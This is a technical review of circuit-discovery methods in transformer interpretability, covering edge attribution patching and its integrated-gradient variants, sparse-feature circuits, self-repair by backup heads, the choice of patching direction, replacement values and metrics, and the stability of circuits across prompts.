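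The QK fix needs more compute for edges. Each upstream component changes a query or key in its own way, so the attention weights must be recalculated for every pair rather than once for each query or key. By the paper's formula, this would multiply the compute for edges into queries and keys by 8 on a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, and by about 107 on a 1,024-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues keep the QK fix for edges but drop GradDrop, which would multiply the work for many edges by 6.5 in a 12-layer model. GradDrop is also less useful for edges, because effects that cancel in a neuron's total are already estimated separately. The earlier neuron with effects of +10 and −9 has one edge to the output and another to the later layer, and both get large estimates. An edge into that neuron can still look unimportant, because its effect combines the two.

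The appendix that makes these recommendations compares how much computation the variants take, but not how accurate they are.

### Screening edges before a slower search

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) to find circuits. EAP averages the absolute value of each edge's estimated effect over many prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

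"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares edge attribution patching (EAP) with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an older method that patches edges one after another and removes those that hardly change the metric. The test was how well each method recovered circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: completing a name, a year, and the documentation of a Python function. EAP matched the known circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. EAP needed only three passes per prompt pair, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests.

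The individual estimates were much less accurate. On the Python task, which used a small model, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so an estimate was typically about twice the true effect. For the edges with the most extreme estimates, the metric changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial rate of change gave too large an estimate.

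These errors put too many edges near the top of the ranking, and testing with real patches can remove the excess edges. So Syed and colleagues ran EAP first, then ran ACDC on the edges it had kept. On the Python task, the combination matched the known circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended it for future work. EAP serves as the screen and ACDC as the check, but ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so it doesn't measure the edge's effect in the intact model.

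A circuit found by hand can also be wrong or incomplete, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a graph neural network trained to find shortest paths, for which theory predicts an optimal circuit of 10 parameters. EAP recovered that circuit from 18,240 edges. But ranking the edges by the size of their weights did too, so the test was too easy to show that gradient estimates are better.

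### Two answers to flat gradients

Hanna and colleagues modified EAP to deal with flat gradients. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the clean and reference prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

EAP-IG estimate of A → B = Δr_A · (average of g_B over m blends)

The experiments use five blends, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. All the edges share the same blended runs, which avoids the separate calculation for each component that made integrated gradients slow in earlier comparisons.

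In the earlier softmax example, the attention weight fell by 0.88, but the clean gradient predicted a fall of only 0.02. If the logit moves evenly between its two values as the prompts blend, averaging the gradient over five blends predicts a fall of 0.78.

Averaging does not make the estimate exact, because blending the prompts changes other activations along with the one being tested. In the earlier example of M = u × v, attribution patching correctly estimated the effect of u as 1, because v is 1 in the clean run. Across the five blends, v averages 1.4, so EAP-IG estimates the effect of u as 1.4.

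Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 Small. They built circuits from the scores and measured each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations on every edge outside it with those from the reference prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model on the clean prompts, and 0 means it performs no better than the whole model on the reference prompts.

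| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|
| Completing a name | No clear gain; both level off at about 0.6 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" after a profession | No clear gain; both exceed 0.8 |
| Completing a year | About 0.1 higher for small circuits |
| Naming a capital's country | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | Much higher; EAP's circuits recover nothing until they have 1,000 edges |
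| Naming a word's category | Much higher; one version is fully faithful at 2,000 edges, when EAP is about halfway |

The version that succeeded on the last task used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its metric. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum, zero, on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP can't use it.

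On the names task, circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8, so estimation error mattered there. On the category task, the best EAP-IG circuits did better than those built from real patching scores, so choosing edges by their individual effects doesn't necessarily give the best set.

The paper's comparison with the true effects of single edges is more relevant to screening. EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges matched the true ranking less closely than EAP's did. Its top-ranked edges included more of the truly important ones than EAP's only for lists of up to about 50. EAP-IG is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who plans to verify a few dozen edges, but this study gives little reason to prefer it for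 several hundred.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG still takes some of its gradients where the curve is flat. For one edge in the name task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path between the two prompts. Their method replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that brings the model's output closest to the output for the reference value. In tests on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, they report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those of earlier gradient methods.

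However, if the metric doesn't change along a flat stretch, a contribution of zero is correct, and the samples taken there are just wasted. Along a curved path like EAP-GP's, the total change in the metric is the sum of each gradient multiplied by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the clean and reference activations. Its scores may still select good circuits, but this gives less reason to treat them as predictions of what a single patch would do.

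### Ranking sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part the dictionary does not capture. Most of the f_i are zero on any given token.

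In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained these dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The dictionaries cover the embeddings and every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Together they have about 620,000 features, while the model has about 12,000 MLP neurons.

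Attribution patching handles features easily because the gradient for a feature is the gradient for the whole activation vector projected onto that feature's direction:

estimated effect of feature i = (f′_i − f_i) · (∇_x m · v_i)

where m is the metric and f′_i is the feature's activity on the reference prompt. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.04. A patch that lowers the feature's activity from 5 to 0 then has an estimated effect of −0.2. The error ε gets an estimate of its own, as one more node in the model.

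Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for each feature or error at each token position, using 30 sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated the true effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps was much more accurate there, so they used it in the rest of the paper. Their version follows a separate path for components at different depths, which makes it slower than EAP-IG.

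Nanda's estimates were also poor for the first MLP layer, and EAP failed on subject-verb agreement partly because it scored the edge from the embeddings to that layer too low. The layer is a single component, so a researcher can patch it directly, whatever its rank. Checking its individual features takes more work, but in Pythia-70M only about five are active per token on average.

### When patching every feature is affordable

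Patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts replaces zero with zero, so its effect is known to be exactly zero without a forward pass. The table shows how many features are active on an average token in the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained.

| Location | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 128 | 127 | 215 | 169 | 132 | 144 |
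| MLP outputs | 5 | 69 | 88 | 160 | 100 | 102 |
| Residual stream | 59 | 54 | 108 | 68 | 61 | 72 |

Including three for the embeddings, that is 1,864 active features per token, or 0.3% of the total. A ten-token pair would need at most about 37,000 patches instead of 6.2 million, even if the two prompts shared no active features. At 100 forward passes a second, this would take six minutes rather than 17 hours. The actual number of patches should be lower, because matched prompts share many features and patching positions before the first difference has no effect.

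Kramár and colleagues make the same point with dictionaries from other researchers, in which 10 to 20 features were active for every 500 neurons. They estimate that using features instead of neurons leaves 20 to 50 times fewer nodes to patch. The saving would be smaller if the two prompts activated different features, since both sets would need checking.

The largest models would still need screening even if sparse features cut the number of nodes by a factor of 50. Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes would fall to 54 million, and patching each of them for a single prompt pair would take 1.7 years at one forward pass a second. Kramár and colleagues also note that nobody knew how sparse a dictionary for a large model could be without losing too much information.

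### Testing the highest-ranked features

Marks and colleagues removed the features they had ranked highest to test them. For subject-verb agreement, removing a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's ability, but they had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same result. On average over four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. These measurements start at layer 2, because features in earlier layers tend to respond to particular words. Results also differed between tasks, and one circuit of 86 nodes, for agreement across a relative clause, recovered only 21% of the performance.

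In a more practical test, a classifier learned to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features with large estimated effects and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as a feature for words associated with women. The accuracies below are for balanced data, where a gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier no longer reveals gender.

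| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Selected neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Selected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison favoured the neurons, since the team chose them using balanced data that the method for features didn't need. Removing features still worked much better, and with retraining it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the estimates found useful features. But the accuracy measures the effect of removing the selected features together, so it doesn't show how many would have passed verification individually.

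### Benchmarks for circuit methods

More recent comparisons usually measure the faithfulness of the whole circuit. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) provides a shared benchmark with a public test set for developing methods, a private one for scoring them, and a leaderboard. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

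The measure doesn't require accurate estimates for individual edges. GIM beat attribution patching on a measure of this kind, but not at finding the heads with the largest individual effects. A researcher choosing a method to screen candidates for verification should therefore look at how many of the largest true effects it ranks near the top, which a circuit leaderboard doesn't show.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Combining the results of several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits, as was filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both strategies are easy to add to a screen. If one method underestimates an important edge and another doesn't, a combined ranking is more likely to keep that edge near the top.

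*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to rank components without reference prompts. It calculates gradients for the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the gradients share. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The scores don't predict the effect of any particular patch, so a researcher would still need prompt pairs for verification.

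### Do the rankings agree?

Combining methods can help only if they disagree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and found that the two methods disagree a great deal. Their scores for heads and MLPs on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

Another measure of overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task. Patching the components that only one method ranks highly would show which of them have large individual effects.

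The top-ranked components also vary between prompts, especially for neurons. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of nodes on each of 1,000 examples and called a node part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of them. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit included a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLPs selected for each example, but only 3.9% of the neurons. In a model with 229,376 neurons, that would be about 900 of the roughly 22,900 selected for a typical example.

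A list of neurons verified on one prompt may therefore contain few that matter on another. Removing the few that recur across prompts reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random neurons. It also mainly affected the task they were found on, whereas removing one task's heads and MLPs often damaged other tasks about as much as its own.

Preliminary results from the same study suggest that circuits made of sparse features are neither consistent across examples nor specific to a task, so features may not be a good compromise between heads and neurons. Li and Subramani ranked nodes by their estimated effects and removed them in groups, so some of the variation between examples could come from estimation errors. Measuring the true effects of the top neurons separately on a few dozen prompts would show how much of the variation remains.

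## What does a verified effect leave unproven?

Activation patching gives the exact effect of one node, for one prompt pair, one metric and one direction of patching. A node with a small effect may still be important, because another part of the model may compensate when a patch disrupts it. A large effect doesn't prove that the node is specific to the behaviour, and the effects of several nodes don't reliably add up when a researcher patches them together.

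### Components that can replace each other

Take two nodes, u and v, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Let the logit difference be

z = 3 · min(1, u + v)

Both nodes are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, and the metric is again ln(1 + e^(−z)).

| Nodes patched | u + v | Logit difference | Metric | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0.049 | – | – |
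| u | 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because the function is flat at u + v = 2, so the screen ranks both nodes last. Verification wouldn't help, since the estimates for the single nodes are correct. The random subsets used to bound missed effects would rarely help either. If a subset includes each node with probability 0.01, u and v appear together in about one run in 10,000.

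Patching every pair would find them, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and 100,000 nodes form about 5 billion.

### Self-repair in trained models

Trained models have backups like this. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers help the model output the right name when it completes a sentence with a name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

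Compensation also happens between whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall causes another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could otherwise explain the effect. Citing that work, Heimersheim and Nanda report that a backup replaces about 70% of a component's contribution. At that rate, a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would have a measured effect of only 0.6. It would usually still be visible, but it would rank below an uncompensated component that adds 1.

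The backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues tested how well several methods rank the eight backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other candidate, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
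| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

Exact measurements of single heads did no better than gradient estimates, so a more accurate screen wouldn't solve the problem. The method that worked measured each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked heads by the increase. This takes two forward passes per candidate and two more for the baselines, or 284 for the 141 candidates. Ranking by the increase in the AtP\* estimate scored 0.938, nearly as high as ranking by the measured increase. By the earlier count for a 12-layer model, it would take about as much computation as 34 forward passes.

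The result depends on removing the right heads first. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, and the average score fell to 0.40. A researcher can therefore run this second search once verification has found the main components. The search wouldn't find u and v in the toy example, because neither node has a visible effect to start from.

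Researchers also disagree about what self-repair is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is always present in the intact model and that removing a component only reveals it. On this account, different ways of removing a component disturb the model by different amounts, so the amount of repair a researcher sees depends partly on the method.

### Patching in the other direction

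Denoising finds both nodes in the toy example. On the reference prompt, restoring either u or v raises the logit difference from 0 to 3. Gradients on the reference prompt also find both nodes. Each has an estimated effect of −1.5 on the metric, compared with a true effect of −0.645, so both would rank high enough for verification.

However, denoising misses components that work only together. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, while denoising the neuron restores the answer even if neither of its inputs is restored.

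Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference as an identity. If each effect is how much the component raises the logit difference, then

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt or the reference prompt. For two nodes that are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, it works out as follows:

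| How the nodes combine | Noising effect of u | Denoising effect of u | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: 3 · min(1, u + v) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Both are necessary: 3 · min(u, v) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| They add up: 1.5u + 1.5v | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a matching result for circuits, so neither direction alone can fully recover a circuit that contains both of the first two kinds of group.

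How much the patching direction matters depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads twice, once by exact noising effects and once by exact denoising effects. The two rankings were almost identical for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.996), where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the reference prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used entirely different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with entirely different names was only 0.15. Backup heads had low noising effects because of negative interactions, while heads that detect a repeated name had denoising effects near zero.

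A researcher can run the screen in both directions and verify the top-ranked nodes from each. Both screens use the same two forward passes, so the second adds only a backward pass, but verifying a node in both directions takes two forward passes instead of one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies a similar check to sets of heads, testing whether patching the same set removes an effect in one direction and recovers it in the other.

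### Prompts, replacement values and metrics

The choice of reference prompt can reduce a component's true effect to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss variations on "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is the second name. If Mary gives the milk in the reference prompt, the answer becomes the first name, so patching can find heads that track either the name or its position. If the reference prompt also begins "Mary and John", the answer is the second name, as in the original. Patching heads that track only the position then has no effect, however important they are to the task.

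Some researchers replace activations with zero or an average instead of activations from a reference prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson point out that any replacement can delete information the model needs and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For instance, replacing Barcelona with Beijing removes evidence for "Spain" and adds evidence for "China". Their method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, which keeps spoofing to a minimum.

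They compared six replacement values for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on name completion:

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched reference prompts | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over reference prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
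| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value from a matched reference prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson argue that most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero comes from spoofing. Matched reference prompts gave effects close to those of optimal ablation, which supports using such prompts when they are available. Optimal ablation doesn't need a matched prompt, but finding each constant by gradient descent takes far more computation than one forward pass per component.

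The metric also affects which components count as important. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 4, "John" has 2, and all other tokens together are equivalent to one token with a logit of 3. A head adds 2 to both names because it detects that a name should come next. Patching it lowers both logits by 2, so the logit difference stays at 2 and the head's effect on it is zero. But the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.67 to 0.26, which raises the negative log probability by 0.94. The log probability reflects the head's role in predicting a name, while the logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

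Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but it can produce false positives in denoising. Before patching, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. They recommend comparing several metrics and checking the individual logits. This adds almost no computation to verification, because one forward pass provides all of them, but the screen needs a separate backward pass for each metric.

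### Effects that disappear in an average

Averaging can also hide the few nodes that Kramár and colleagues saw respond to only one name. In their 120 prompt pairs, each of the six names is the right answer 20 times. A node with an effect of 0.6 on one name's 20 pairs and none on the others would have an average effect of 0.1, so it would rank below a node with an effect of 0.15 on every pair. That ranking is a mistake if the researcher wants to find everything the model uses for any of the names, rather than just the mechanism common to all of them.

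A researcher can find such nodes by averaging the effects separately for each name. The researcher also has to average the screen's estimates this way, or the nodes may never reach verification.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much exact effects vary between prompts by patching the edges of GPT-2 Small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

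Averaging over enough prompts makes the variation in the exact effects manageable. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the average effect takes 25 prompts if the standard deviation is half the average, and 100 if it equals the average. More prompts would not remove any error that the estimates share across prompts.

### From single effects to a circuit

The top-ranked components may not form a faithful circuit even if their single effects are accurate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. A set of 20 components has 1,048,555 such terms. In GPT-2 Small, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference for name completion by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit did, so patching the other 118 heads as well offset part of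 the drop.

Two joint patches can check a verified list, and each takes one forward pass per prompt pair. The first patches all the listed components at once. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects, some of the components probably compensate for one another. The second patches everything outside the list, which tests whether the listed components are enough on their own.

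The second test can pass even when the list is incomplete. In the toy example, a circuit containing only u or only v works perfectly. Gong and colleagues lowered the measured incompleteness of a name-completion circuit from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding the heads their method selected.

Choosing a circuit from a ranking also makes the result less stable. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search with EAP-IG. The average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was higher for new datasets from the same source (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). This gap is puzzling because new datasets of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones.

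Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. But one circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28, so the overlap couldn't have been higher than 0.36. The circuits shared only about three edges, but part of the difference comes from how many edges each version kept rather than which edges matter.

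Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. For a verified list, this check needs no new forward passes if the researcher has saved each node's effect on each prompt pair, but it covers only the nodes already measured. The overlap measure also treats all edges equally, so it could be low even when the important edges are stable and only those with small effects change.

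### Is the component specific to the behaviour?

Li and Subramani found that removing one task's heads and MLPs often damaged other tasks about as much as that task. Across six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

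Removing a circuit's heads and MLPs usually did more damage than removing the same number and type of random components, so most of these circuits mattered. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task.

Even when components appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits, removing them usually damaged other tasks as much as that one. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

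These results don't show that activation patching would find the same components. Li and Subramani set activations to zero, which removes everything a component does, including work unrelated to the task. Patching from a matched prompt leaves most of that work intact. They got similar results with average activations from the reference prompts, but an average can also erase details that both prompts in a pair share. A more direct test would patch the verified components on matched prompt pairs from unrelated tasks and check whether their effects are just as large.
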